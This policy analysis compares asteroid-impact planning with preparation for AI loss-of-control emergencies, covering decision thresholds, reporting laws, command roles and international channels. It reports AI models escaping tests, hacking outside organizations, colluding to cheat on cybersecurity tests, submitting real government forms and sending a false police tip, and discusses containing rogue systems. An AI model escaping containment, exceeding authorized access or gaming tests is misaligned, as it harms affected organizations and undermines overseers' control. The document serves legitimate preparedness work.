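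Nobody opposed reconnaissance, and many participants wanted information as soon as possible. But senior US leaders thought Congress would probably not pay for a mission until the impact was certain. "Congress will tell us to wait," one participant wrote. Congress might act differently in a real emergency. NASA's leaders planned to use the delay to study missions and look for spacecraft that could change course to visit the asteroid.

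Waiting for certainty could have taken longer than seven months, because specialists warned that the November observations might not move the probability to 0% or 100%. Waiting until November would also have meant missing the first flyby launch, which was only 19 months away even in April, while a flyby spacecraft typically takes three years to build. The later launch would still have been 34 months away in November, so the wait would probably have delayed knowledge about the asteroid by about a year without ruling out the whole mission.

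Participants had trouble seeing such trade-offs because their timelines showed when each spacecraft would launch and arrive, but not when somebody had to approve it. NASA recommended identifying these decision points and the money needed at each one. Leaders wanted to know how much they had to commit immediately, not just the total. An official from the Department of Homeland Security suggested briefing leaders by working backward from the impact, showing which options they would lose if they did nothing. A long enough delay might leave a nuclear device as the only option.

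A participant from US Space Command proposed agreeing in advance on how much risk to accept, then choosing missions that would bring the risk below that level. NASA has worked in the opposite order, finding out what it can do and then calculating the remaining risk. Agreeing on a tolerance in advance could avoid a long argument in every new case, but somebody would have to defend that tolerance in public, including the deaths it allowed for.

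Participants in other exercises recommended preparations short of a launch. In *Planetary Defense Conference Exercise 2017*, one working group advised against building or launching anything at a 1% impact probability, but wanted planning to start and telescopes to collect as much data as possible. Another group proposed about half a dozen early design studies. Even at an 18% impact probability in the 2025 scenario, the SMPAG recommendations that Fast and colleagues list went no further than early design work, simulations and possibly redirecting a spacecraft already in flight.

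### Comparing the cost of acting with the expected loss

A simple rule helps with actions that directly reduce harm. Suppose an action costs C and has a chance e of averting a loss L if the emergency is real. If p is the probability that the emergency is real, the action prevents p × e × L of damage on average. It is worth taking when

p > C / (e × L)

Suppose an AI company suspects that one of its systems has escaped its control. Isolating the affected data center would cost $50 million. If the escape is real, isolation would have a 50% chance of averting a $10 billion loss, for an expected saving of $5 billion. The cost is 1% of that saving, so the company should isolate the data center if it puts the chance of a real escape above 1%, even if it thinks the alarm is probably false.

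The threshold depends equally on all three inputs. It would rise to 10% if isolation cost ten times as much, was a tenth as effective or protected against a tenth of the loss. Experts who disagree about the numbers may still agree on what to do. At a 14% probability, for example, isolation is worthwhile whether the possible loss is $1 billion or $100 billion.

The rule works badly for very large losses. It treats a $10 billion loss as ten times as bad as a $1 billion loss, although a government might reasonably pay extra to avoid a disaster it could not recover from. If the possible loss is human extinction, almost any probability seems to justify almost any action. Officials therefore need separate limits on drastic measures, such as a minimum standard of evidence.

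### When an option expires before the evidence arrives

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but officials can often wait. In the earlier example of a system that may have copied itself, the estimate was 14%. The network logs due at six o'clock had a 17% chance of raising it to about 75% and an 83% chance of lowering it to about 1.7%.

If isolation costs $50 million, waiting for the logs has no benefit, because even a reassuring result would leave the probability above the 1% threshold and so would not change the decision.

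If isolation costs $400 million, the threshold is 8% and the logs matter a lot. The table shows the average benefit minus the cost, assuming responders who wait isolate the data center only if the logs show suspicious traffic.

| Choice | Chance that isolation averts the loss | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate now | 50% | $300 million |
| Wait until six | Still 50% | About $560 million |
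| Wait until six | Down to 29% | About $300 million |
| Wait until six | Down to 0% | None |

Waiting is better if isolation will work almost as well at six, because responders will usually avoid an unnecessary expense. Waiting is worse if the system can spread so far by then that isolation has less than about a 29% chance of averting the loss. If isolation will no longer work at all by then, responders have to decide using their current 14% estimate.

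Responders may also be able to pay for more time. A temporary block on outside connections that kept isolation fully effective until six would be worth up to about $260 million, the difference between the first two rows. Early design studies for asteroid missions similarly keep a later launch possible before anyone pays for it. This practice applies to AI incidents with little change, although responders might have hours rather than years to arrange it.

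### What false alarms cost

A low threshold produces many false alarms. If a company isolates a data center whenever the probability of an emergency is exactly 1%, and its estimates are accurate, it will do so unnecessarily 99 times for every real emergency. The 100 isolations will cost $5 billion and avert an average of $5 billion in losses. Above 1%, the policy saves more than it costs on average, but most isolations will still be unnecessary.

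Planetary defense limits this expense by tying the cheaper steps to lower probabilities. IAWN issues a warning when the probability of impact passes 1%. If the asteroid is also over 50 meters, SMPAG starts planning missions and the United States considers reconnaissance. A US mission to prevent the impact has to wait until the probability passes 10%. Alarms about asteroids the size of 2024 YR4 should also come only about once every 50 years. AI companies have far more to investigate. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. If a company isolated a data center in just 1% of 10,000 incidents, it would spend $5 billion at the invented price.

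Repeated false alarms can also make the next response less effective. If staff became slower to obey and the chance of averting the loss fell from 50% to 25%, the threshold would double to 2%. Backup systems lower the threshold because they reduce the damage a shutdown causes. Gruetzemacher argues that officials would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew society could cope.

AI planners should set separate thresholds for warning and acting, as planetary defense does. For example, a company could notify a government contact at a very low threshold but require much stronger evidence before shutting anything down.

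### AI reporting rules

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents," which include loss of control, as Stix and colleagues point out. Loss of control counts only when somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but it excludes tests designed to produce such behavior and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

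Under the law as enacted, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers can show that they comply by following the Act's Code of Practice, which treats loss of control as a risk they must assess and reduce. The code allows two days for a first report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

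These deadlines would help regulators learn from an incident, but most are too long for responders who need to contain one. In the $400 million example, a delay of a few hours could make isolation useless.

Company frameworks usually have a different kind of threshold, based on what a model can do rather than what it has done. Google DeepMind, for example, has committed to assessing abilities that could help a system undermine human control. A result above the threshold might lead a company to add safeguards before releasing a model, but it would not help an engineer decide whether to shut down a model that was behaving strangely.

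### Gruetzemacher's incident classes

Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of loss-of-control incident, according to the response they justify:

- Class 0: the developer can contain the incident without restricting more than a single data center.
- Class 1: authorities need to shut down groups of data centers, disrupt networks or disable robots.
- Class 2: authorities need to shut down critical infrastructure such as power on a wide scale, despite the catastrophic harm this would cause.

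This framework divides an incident into detection, verification, response and recovery. Responders first contain the system and then remove the threat, because a contained system might have left dormant copies on other devices and could start again once the restrictions ended.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidents from cases in which a system works against people. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for humans to follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading during a crash. Against a hostile system, he prefers steps that officials authorize one at a time and keep in place until they verify that it is safe to lift them.

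Gruetzemacher's classes are useful for preparing responses in advance, but they can't serve as triggers. Responders would need to know how drastic a response was justified before they could assign a class, which is the decision they need help with. He leaves detection and verification out of his framework, so he doesn't say which signs should move an incident from one class to the next. Responders also might not know at first whether they faced an accident or a hostile system.

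Automatic circuit-breakers still look promising for steps that use few resources and can be reversed. If a step is worth taking at a probability of 0.1%, meeting to decide whether the probability is 2% or 14% wastes time. Gruetzemacher generally rules out automatic triggers for Class 2, because a false alarm could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people.

### Last-resort options against a rogue AI

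An alert threshold is of little use unless responders have an effective action to take when it is crossed. Gruetzemacher summarizes a 2025 analysis in which RAND's Vermeer examined ways to stop a rogue AI worldwide. The options include shutting down the internet, setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, and using other AI tools against the rogue system. One tool would hunt down and destroy the rogue system. Another, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread quickly and compete with it for computing resources.

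All of these have serious problems. Vermeer thinks a complete global network shutdown would be particularly difficult and is unsure whether digital vermin could compete with a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher thinks the hunting tool would probably need as much freedom as the system it was hunting, so using it might create a second emergency. He thinks these tools would be more useful after containment than during it, because they would not immediately cut off the computers and networks that a rogue AI needs.

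Under the cost rule, the most destructive options would rarely make sense. Suppose an electromagnetic pulse would do $1 trillion of damage and have a 20% chance of stopping the system. Even if officials were certain that the emergency was real, the pulse would be justified only if the possible loss from the emergency exceeded $5 trillion. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise suggested such weapons without knowing how they would use them. An exercise would test the idea better if its organizers gave players a damage estimate and asked what evidence they would need before accepting that damage.

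### Testing the triggers on the 2026 escapes

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents had left test environments or entered other organizations' systems. The incidents and the public statements about them came in this order:

- In spring, a group of OpenAI models began working together to cheat on cybersecurity tests. Staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).
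- In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Mousicos (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, reported.
- By 31 July, Anthropic had said that its models had left a test and hacked three organizations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026).
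- On 5 August, OpenAI disclosed two more cases on the same day that the UK AI Security Institute published its own findings, according to Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*.
- On 7 September, the British AI minister described several of that summer's incidents to Parliament.

The first entry gives the time the cheating began, and the others give the dates of public statements. The companies may have told governments or the affected organizations earlier.

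SB 53's loss-of-control clause probably would not have applied, because nobody appears to have been injured. It is less clear whether the deception clause would have. That clause excludes tests designed to produce deception, but a cybersecurity test is not obviously one of those, so the exclusion might not apply. The company would also have to conclude that its own model had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk, which it has good reason to avoid saying.

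Entering another organization's systems fits better under the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. But the five-day reporting deadline starts only when a company learns that its model was involved, so a company whose staff overlook a breach for weeks can still report it on time.

These would probably be Class 0 incidents at most in Gruetzemacher's framework, and Stix and colleagues would probably call them deviations. Those labels describe the harm reasonably well, but they would also put some of the clearest warnings so far in the lowest category, where an official could easily ignore them.

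The cost rule would have favored quick isolation, since stopping a test disrupts little, but it could not have helped while nobody knew anything was wrong. In cases like OpenAI's in the spring, better monitoring would probably have helped more than a lower threshold.

A notification trigger for loss of control could instead be an AI system entering a computer system that its operators did not authorize it to use. Engineers could check this in the logs without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The company would then have a few hours to tell the affected organization and a government contact. Far fewer incidents would meet this trigger than the tens of thousands under investigation, so the recipients could read every notice. A second trigger, such as a system continuing to run after its operators tried to stop it, could start the discussion about wider containment.

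This trigger would work less well for misuse, because criminals break into computers every day with and without AI. The number of hospitals or power companies affected would be a better trigger for alerting the government. The company can also take a cheaper first step by suspending the attacker's account. If suspension costs $10,000 and has a 30% chance of preventing an attack that would cause a $100 million loss, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of that attack is above about 0.03%.

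Shutting down the model for every customer is a harder choice. If a shutdown would cost $100 million and have a 50% chance of averting a $10 billion loss, it is worth the cost once the company is at least 2% sure the threat is real. If the attackers could easily switch to a model they had already downloaded, the chance of averting the loss might be only 10%, and the company would need to be at least 10% sure.

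## Who is in charge: agencies, local responders and companies

These calculations are useful only if someone has the authority to act on them. For an asteroid threat, US officials have already put in writing who is responsible for most tasks, and the 2022 exercise tested those arrangements from NASA down to a single county.

### From NASA to Forsyth County

When NASA learns of a serious threat, it notifies the White House and other federal agencies under a policy that lists whom to contact. Participants in the 2022 exercise judged this procedure sufficient, according to NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 4 After Action Report* (2022). They suggested also sending notifications through the White House Situation Room, and said the White House's channel for scientific advice was "largely dormant".

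Participants relied on two general systems for the response on the ground. The National Response Framework guides how federal, state and local bodies work together in any disaster, and the National Incident Management System gives them a common vocabulary and command structure. Both proved flexible enough for an asteroid. Emergency managers in North Carolina expected to use their everyday methods on a much larger scale.

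The local participants also found problems that few people in Washington would have noticed. Care homes had evacuation plans, for example, but would probably send residents to sister homes that might also be in the impact area. Many people would refuse to leave even if the governor ordered them to.

Some agencies responsible for asteroid hazards had a limited understanding of the incident management system, so NASA recommended a basic course. In its 2024 list of progress since the exercise, NASA still only recommended a quick review for scientists.

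This part of the response carries over to AI with little change, because people without power need water and medicine whatever caused the outage. Help from neighboring states is less dependable, because an asteroid would damage one region, whereas a cyberattack could disable hospitals in 20 states at once and leave none nearby with ambulances to spare. Disaster plans also don't settle who may order a company to shut down an AI model.

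### When NASA should hand over to FEMA

Six days before the fictional impact, participants were still asking when NASA should hand the lead to FEMA, although the impact had been certain for eight weeks. NASA recorded the question without a follow-up action and left it out of the 11 gaps it published. The 2024 progress check covered those 11 gaps, so it did not include the question.

The handover is difficult because the two agencies' work overlaps. FEMA has to prepare an evacuation while NASA is still measuring the asteroid. NASA's scientists would have to keep working under FEMA's lead.

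In an AI emergency, the first handover would usually be from the developer to the government. One possible rule is that the developer leads while it can contain the system on machines it controls, and a named agency takes over once anyone else has to act, such as a cloud provider or a power company. Engineers could often check this quickly, but they might argue for hours about whether an incident was "serious". The agency should also be able to take over on its own judgment, in case the developer has missed a copy of the system elsewhere.

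In a misuse case, the developer owns few of the attackers' or victims' machines, so the government would need to lead from the start while the developer suspended accounts and supplied records.

### One expert team and its maps

Three centers calculate an asteroid's orbit, but a single group at NASA's Ames center, the Asteroid Threat Assessment Project, modeled the damage. The 2022 participants called this kind of dependence a "single point of failure" because nobody else had the group's expertise or code. By 2024, the group had trained more people to run its models. That helps if somebody falls ill, but the new staff would repeat any error in the models. NASA's other recommendation, to bring in models from the Energy and Defense Departments, would do more to catch such errors.

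About 95% of the feedback on the 2022 visuals was favorable, even though participants needed an expert to explain the maps. One suggestion was to separate the region where damage might occur from the size of the damaged area, which the maps had combined. NASA also considered stationing an expert with local responders.

AI responders may depend even more on a few people, because everyone who can interpret a new model's behavior might work on one team at one company. An exercise could test that dependence by announcing that the team's leader is unreachable.

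Local officials would also need someone to interpret technical information for them. Several emergency managers in the 2022 exercise wanted more information about damage and less about space missions. In an AI emergency, local officials would similarly want to know which services might fail, when, and how sure the experts were, rather than get a detailed account of how the model escaped. If the only interpreter worked for the developer, officials could not easily tell whether a vague answer reflected real uncertainty or concern about legal liability.

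### Timetables that depend on one another

In the 2024 exercise, the schedules for space missions, ground preparation and public messages depended on one another. A late decision to launch a flyby mission would have delayed detailed planning on the ground and left officials with less to tell the public. NASA recommended that agencies work out what information they need from one another and when.

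An AI emergency could raise the same problem within a single afternoon. In the earlier example, responders put the chance that a system had copied itself at 14% and expected network logs at six o'clock. Suppose they are considering isolating a data center at six, and a hospital that uses it needs four hours to switch to backup systems. Somebody must warn the hospital by two, before the logs are ready. If isolation costs $400 million, responders will go ahead only if the logs look bad, so about five times out of six the hospital will have switched unnecessarily. The precaution may well be worth it, but the hospital should agree to the arrangement beforehand.

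### Who would lead in the United States

As of early December 2026, no published US plan appears to name an agency to lead the response to a loss of control over AI. The closest thing to a lead is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing the system companies will use to report incidents. FEMA's head is not among the task force's four leaders.

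The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force's remit reportedly includes how Washington should respond to incidents (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). The federal role is therefore still undecided, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described the Cabinet factions that the task force must reconcile as "fiercely divided".

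The task force's authority is also unclear. In October it told companies that disclosing and fixing incidents was a national security obligation, but it specified no penalties, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael would use export controls and other executive powers against uncooperative companies. Export controls might change a company's behavior over several months, but they would not isolate a data center within hours.

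*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), signed in June, aims to promote AI innovation and security. Its first deadlines were for protecting the government's national security and defense systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The table compares who would probably do each job. The AI column is partly a guess based on what each body is doing now.

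| Job | Asteroid | AI loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the threat | Observatories around the world | The developer, or an affected organization |
| Assessing it | NASA, with European centers checking the orbit | Mostly the developer |
| Warning federal agencies | NASA | The developer |
| Stopping it | Space agencies, if there is time | The developer, while the system is on its machines |
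| Helping people on the ground | FEMA, states and counties | FEMA, states and counties |

A serious misuse case would fit existing arrangements better, since CISA and law enforcement already deal with cyberattacks.

### National plans for AI emergencies

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers write escalation procedures, practice them regularly and prepare rapid ways to contain a system. It also recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise the alarm. That protection matters because an employee may be the only person willing to tell outsiders about a problem.

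US agencies have since filled part of the gap. In October 2026 the national standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also define near-misses and want companies to run drills and be able to block or terminate an agent quickly.

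However, the agencies have left a common severity score for future work, and for now each company is supposed to set its own. One company may rate an incident "severe" that another would rate "moderate", which would leave a federal official unsure whether to take over. The definition also excludes actions that an attacker caused, so responders to a misuse case would need other guidance.

China has gone further in placing AI within its general disaster system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Chinese emergency law divides the work into four phases:

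- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. AI providers are expected to monitor their services continuously, act quickly in emergencies and review their response afterward.

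A shared severity scale would help American planners too, and using an existing disaster system means officials don't have to learn a new one during a crisis. But Zhang and colleagues think China's rules still deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They propose that developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply when a model becomes dangerously capable. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Because the proposal focuses on prevention, it does little to show who would command a response if prevention failed. The UK is still developing its own response and hasn't published who would be in command either.

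### When the company holds the evidence

In an AI emergency, the developer may hold nearly all the evidence. Two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 show the problem. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model in testing was meant to work on a mock government form. The mock form would not load, so the model filed the real one on the State Department's live website. It submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them and apparently learned where they had come from only when Anthropic told it on 8 October.

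In the other case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the problem, so a stricter reporting deadline would have saved only days. The police had the tip, but Anthropic had the records that could identify its source.

### Should the developer have NASA's role?

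NASA gathers the evidence, assesses the threat and warns everyone else. The main argument for letting the developer do this in an AI emergency is speed. Its engineers have the logs, know the system and can often shut it down. An agency that took over in the first hour would have to ask them what to do. Anthropic also reported both incidents itself, which suggests that companies will sometimes disclose embarrassing failures. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require collaboration with the government and others.

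Unlike NASA, an AI developer may have caused the emergency. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, would help prevent the next incident but also help anyone suing or prosecuting the company.

The developer also weighs different costs. In the earlier example, isolating a data center cost $50 million and had a 50% chance of averting a $10 billion loss, so it was worthwhile if the probability of a real escape was above 1%. If the developer expected to pay only 5% of the loss, isolation would save it money only if that probability was above 20%. At an estimate of 14%, the developer would be better off leaving the data center running, even though isolation would prevent $700 million of damage on average.

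Making developers pay for more of the harm would narrow this difference, but it could also lead them to disclose less. The Trump administration has supported both more and less liability. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In November, task force officials recommended easing liability so that companies would disclose more (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). These aims are compatible if a company remains liable for the damage but reporting promptly doesn't count against it. Under the EU's code of practice, a report is already not considered an admission of wrongdoing.

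A developer also has a narrower view than NASA does. The developer can see its own systems but not its competitors', and if criminals run a downloaded model on their own computers, developers may have no logs of its use.

In an AI incident, NASA's role would probably be better divided between the developer and a government team. The developer would take the first steps to contain the system and hand over its records, while the government team would make its own assessment and issue the warnings. That team would need access and training before an emergency, and there is little public evidence that the US government has one ready.

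### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could partly fill this gap. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found that detecting a loss of control depended largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA advises companies to work with independent auditors and evaluators.

Evaluators who already worked inside a company would know its systems and staff, so they could check its account of an emergency much faster than an agency starting from nothing.

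Private evaluators would be only a partial substitute for a government team. Because the guidance is voluntary, a company could limit what its evaluators saw or passed on, and it might withhold records that officials need to decide whether to shut down a data center. The evaluators also could not order a shutdown.

If several companies used the same evaluator, they could also recreate the problem NASA had with its damage modelers, because one small organization might have to check two emergencies in the same week. Before relying on these evaluators, planners should settle whether the evaluators may call the government without the company's permission and who would replace them if they were unavailable.

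## Coordination between countries

A clear chain of command in Washington would not be enough when an asteroid's risk corridor, the band of places it could hit, crosses a dozen countries, or when an AI system copies itself to servers abroad. For asteroids, governments have one group assess the threat and another decide what to do about it.

### Who assesses, who advises and who decides

According to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) had 61 signatories in 28 countries by February 2025, including observatories and independent astronomers. When IAWN issues a warning, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs informs member states. SMPAG, which had 19 members, sends its recommendations on space missions to the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The committee passes them on, and governments decide whether to launch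 a mission, alone or together.

In the 2024 exercise, some participants expected SMPAG to choose the mission, and its chair had to tell them that the "A" stands for "advisory". They understood after that, but in a real case a government with the same misconception might wait for a decision that SMPAG has no power to make.

The mistake is understandable, because nobody has settled how governments would choose. Years earlier, in *Legal Issues in Planetary Defense*, Drube and Harris asked SMPAG who at the UN could authorize a deflection and whether a country acting in self-defense would need permission. In 2024, NASA still found the decision process unclear in the United States and internationally.

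Most of the participating countries had no procedure for an asteroid notification and expected to adapt procedures for other events, such as satellites falling out of orbit. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, said it had experience sending alerts to people in countries without a national warning system, but the US government has since dismantled the agency.

Many participants thought disaster preparation on the ground would benefit from its own equivalent of IAWN or SMPAG, while others suggested relying on existing bodies. The UN's Early Warnings for All program, for example, focuses on extreme weather but could offer a similar way to issue asteroid warnings. A UN official also pointed to international organizations' joint plan for radiation emergencies.

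### A deflection that moves the risk

A mission that makes the world safer can still endanger a particular country. Several spacecraft hitting an asteroid in turn, or an ion engine pushing it slowly, would move the expected impact point across other countries before moving it off Earth. If the mission failed partway, the asteroid would hit wherever that point had reached.

Suppose an asteroid is certain to hit country A, and four spacecraft must strike it to make it miss Earth. After one strike it would hit country B, after two strikes country C, and after three strikes country D. Each spacecraft has an independent 90% chance of working.

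| Spacecraft that work | Chance | Country hit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | None |
| 3 | 29% | D |
| 2 | 5% | C |
| 1 | 0.4% | B |
| 0 | 0.01% | A |

The mission cuts the chance of an impact from 100% to 34%, but it gives country D, which had been in no danger, a 29% chance of being hit. Sending one spare spacecraft would reduce D's risk to about 7%, and a second would reduce it to about 1.5%. Spares might settle much of the dispute, although they would help less if all the spacecraft shared a design flaw.

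Planners would also have to choose whether to speed the asteroid up or slow it down. These options move the impact point in opposite directions along the corridor, so the choice determines which countries bear the temporary risk.

International law gives countries little incentive to deflect an asteroid that threatens another country. SMPAG (2021), which summarizes the work of the group's legal experts, concludes that no country has to help another in any particular way. But under the 1972 Liability Convention, a country that launches a spacecraft must pay for any damage the spacecraft causes on the ground, even if the country took every reasonable precaution. The experts think this would ordinarily cover damage by an asteroid that the spacecraft had diverted, although the spacecraft would be only an indirect cause. A country that tried to save one country from an asteroid might therefore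 have to pay another for a destroyed city, when it would have owed nothing for not acting.

The experts call many of their conclusions tentative and recommend discussing liability before a mission. In *Enabling planetary defense*, Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026) suggest that countries could share liability by adopting a detailed SMPAG plan by consensus, since they could then arguably all count as having procured the launch. Kendal and colleagues concede that current legal norms probably don't support this. A compensation agreement signed before launch looks more practical, since it would give D something in return for the added risk.

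### A nuclear mission by one country

During the 2024 exercise, one participant asked how the United States would feel if a hostile country in the risk corridor decided on its own to use a nuclear device. Kendal and colleagues think a country that faced a serious impact and could not depend on others would probably act alone.

Such a country would have technical reasons to choose a nuclear device. In the 2024 scenario, one device would have been enough even if the asteroid was unusually heavy, while deflecting it by impact might have taken as many as 12 spacecraft. One large push would also be less likely to leave the impact point in a neighboring country. Non-nuclear methods raise the fewest treaty problems, but they are the most likely to move the risk gradually across other countries.

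SMPAG's experts identify three treaties that stand in the way:

- The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from stationing nuclear weapons in space. The experts think a nuclear device counts as a weapon whatever its purpose.
- The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits any nuclear explosion in space.
- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts who may have nuclear devices and prevents countries from handing them over, which would complicate a joint mission.

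Each treaty binds only the countries that joined it. Kendal and colleagues suggest that the 1963 treaty might not apply far from Earth, because its purpose was to protect the human environment. That reading seems strained, since the treaty covers nuclear explosions in outer space and makes no exception for distance.

A country could still claim necessity, but it would have to show that the threat was clearly and objectively established, that nothing else could prevent the impact, and that the mission would not seriously harm other countries' essential interests. This argument would have been weak in the 2024 scenario, which left time for several alternatives. It would become stronger as time for those alternatives ran out, so a government that wanted to use a nuclear device could improve its legal position by delaying.

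The UN Security Council could authorize a nuclear mission despite the treaties, but any of its five permanent members could veto the authorization. The General Assembly could recommend a mission, but that would not override the treaties. Other countries could consent to the mission, but any that objected or stayed silent could still complain.

IAWN's independence from the decision would be especially useful in this dispute. Few other countries would be convinced by one that justified a nuclear launch with its own secret calculations, but they would find it hard to dismiss a published figure that several centers had checked.

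### What an AI counterpart would need

An AI emergency involves the same four jobs as an asteroid threat: assessing the evidence, warning every government, proposing responses and deciding among them. However, governments would have to act much faster. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) works by consensus, but a committee could not agree in an afternoon on a response to a spreading AI system. It would have to prepare its advice beforehand, as instructions for blocking connections, canceling stolen passwords and searching for copies of the system. Each government would also need a contact available at any hour.

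Countries would need rules about sharing information too. SMPAG's experts think the Outer Space Treaty and basic considerations of humanity require countries to share what they know about an impact threat. They also conclude that a country that issues a careful warning in good faith is not liable under international law if the warning is wrong, although somebody might still sue in a national court. No treaty appears to create a comparable duty to warn about an AI emergency. Protection for false alarms made in good faith might be easier to negotiate first, because governments would give up little and early warnings would become less risky.

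Nuclear accidents may offer a better legal model for AI incidents than asteroids do, because a nuclear accident has an operator and a home country with reasons to keep quiet. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, countries had adopted a convention requiring members to notify other countries of accidents whose radiation could cross borders.

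### The AI bodies and channels of 2026

The closest existing body to an international technical network is a group of government AI institutes and offices, including those of the United States, the UK, Japan and the European Union. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members compare methods of testing AI models. This could help them agree on what a test result means, but comparing methods is different from running an emergency warning service. China is not a member of the network.

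China takes part in international planning for asteroid threats. Its space agency and NASA both attended the February 2025 meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG). Congress has barred NASA since 2011 from working directly with China without special permission, but SMPAG gives the two agencies' specialists a place to meet. In the 2024 exercise, a Pentagon official suggested approaching China quietly about preventing the impact.

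Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States wanted a "notification mechanism" with China for serious AI incidents, according to Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026). At the end of the visit, both governments announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The quoted passages do not specify what would trigger a message, who would receive it or how quickly they would have to reply.

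EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that the U.S.-China channel was still being planned on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a speech. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that it would cover serious incidents involving each country's models. The channel might not be enough if criminals in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack American hospitals, because China might know nothing about the attack and the United States might not know whom to ask for help.

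A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, according to the Pentagon. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore concentrates on building regular contact before an emergency. The September agreement may help a little, since the two countries also decided to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

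In September 2024, AI scientists from China, the United States and other countries met in Venice and called for an international body through which national AI safety authorities would work together on incident reporting and contingency plans. Such a body would resemble IAWN more closely than a hotline between two governments does, because countries without a leading AI company could also receive warnings.

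### Suspicion and secrets

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) can warn countries about an asteroid without saying who caused it, but a country that warns others about an AI emergency might appear to be admitting fault or lying. If the United States told China that an American AI system had escaped and was attacking Chinese networks, Chinese officials would have to consider whether the United States had launched the attack itself and invented the escape as cover. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced the same problem from the U.S. side, since they did not know at first whether to treat China as an attacker or a partner.

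Misuse makes the suspicion worse because a government may actually be responsible. A state that had secretly ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to deny it or to learn how much the victim knew.

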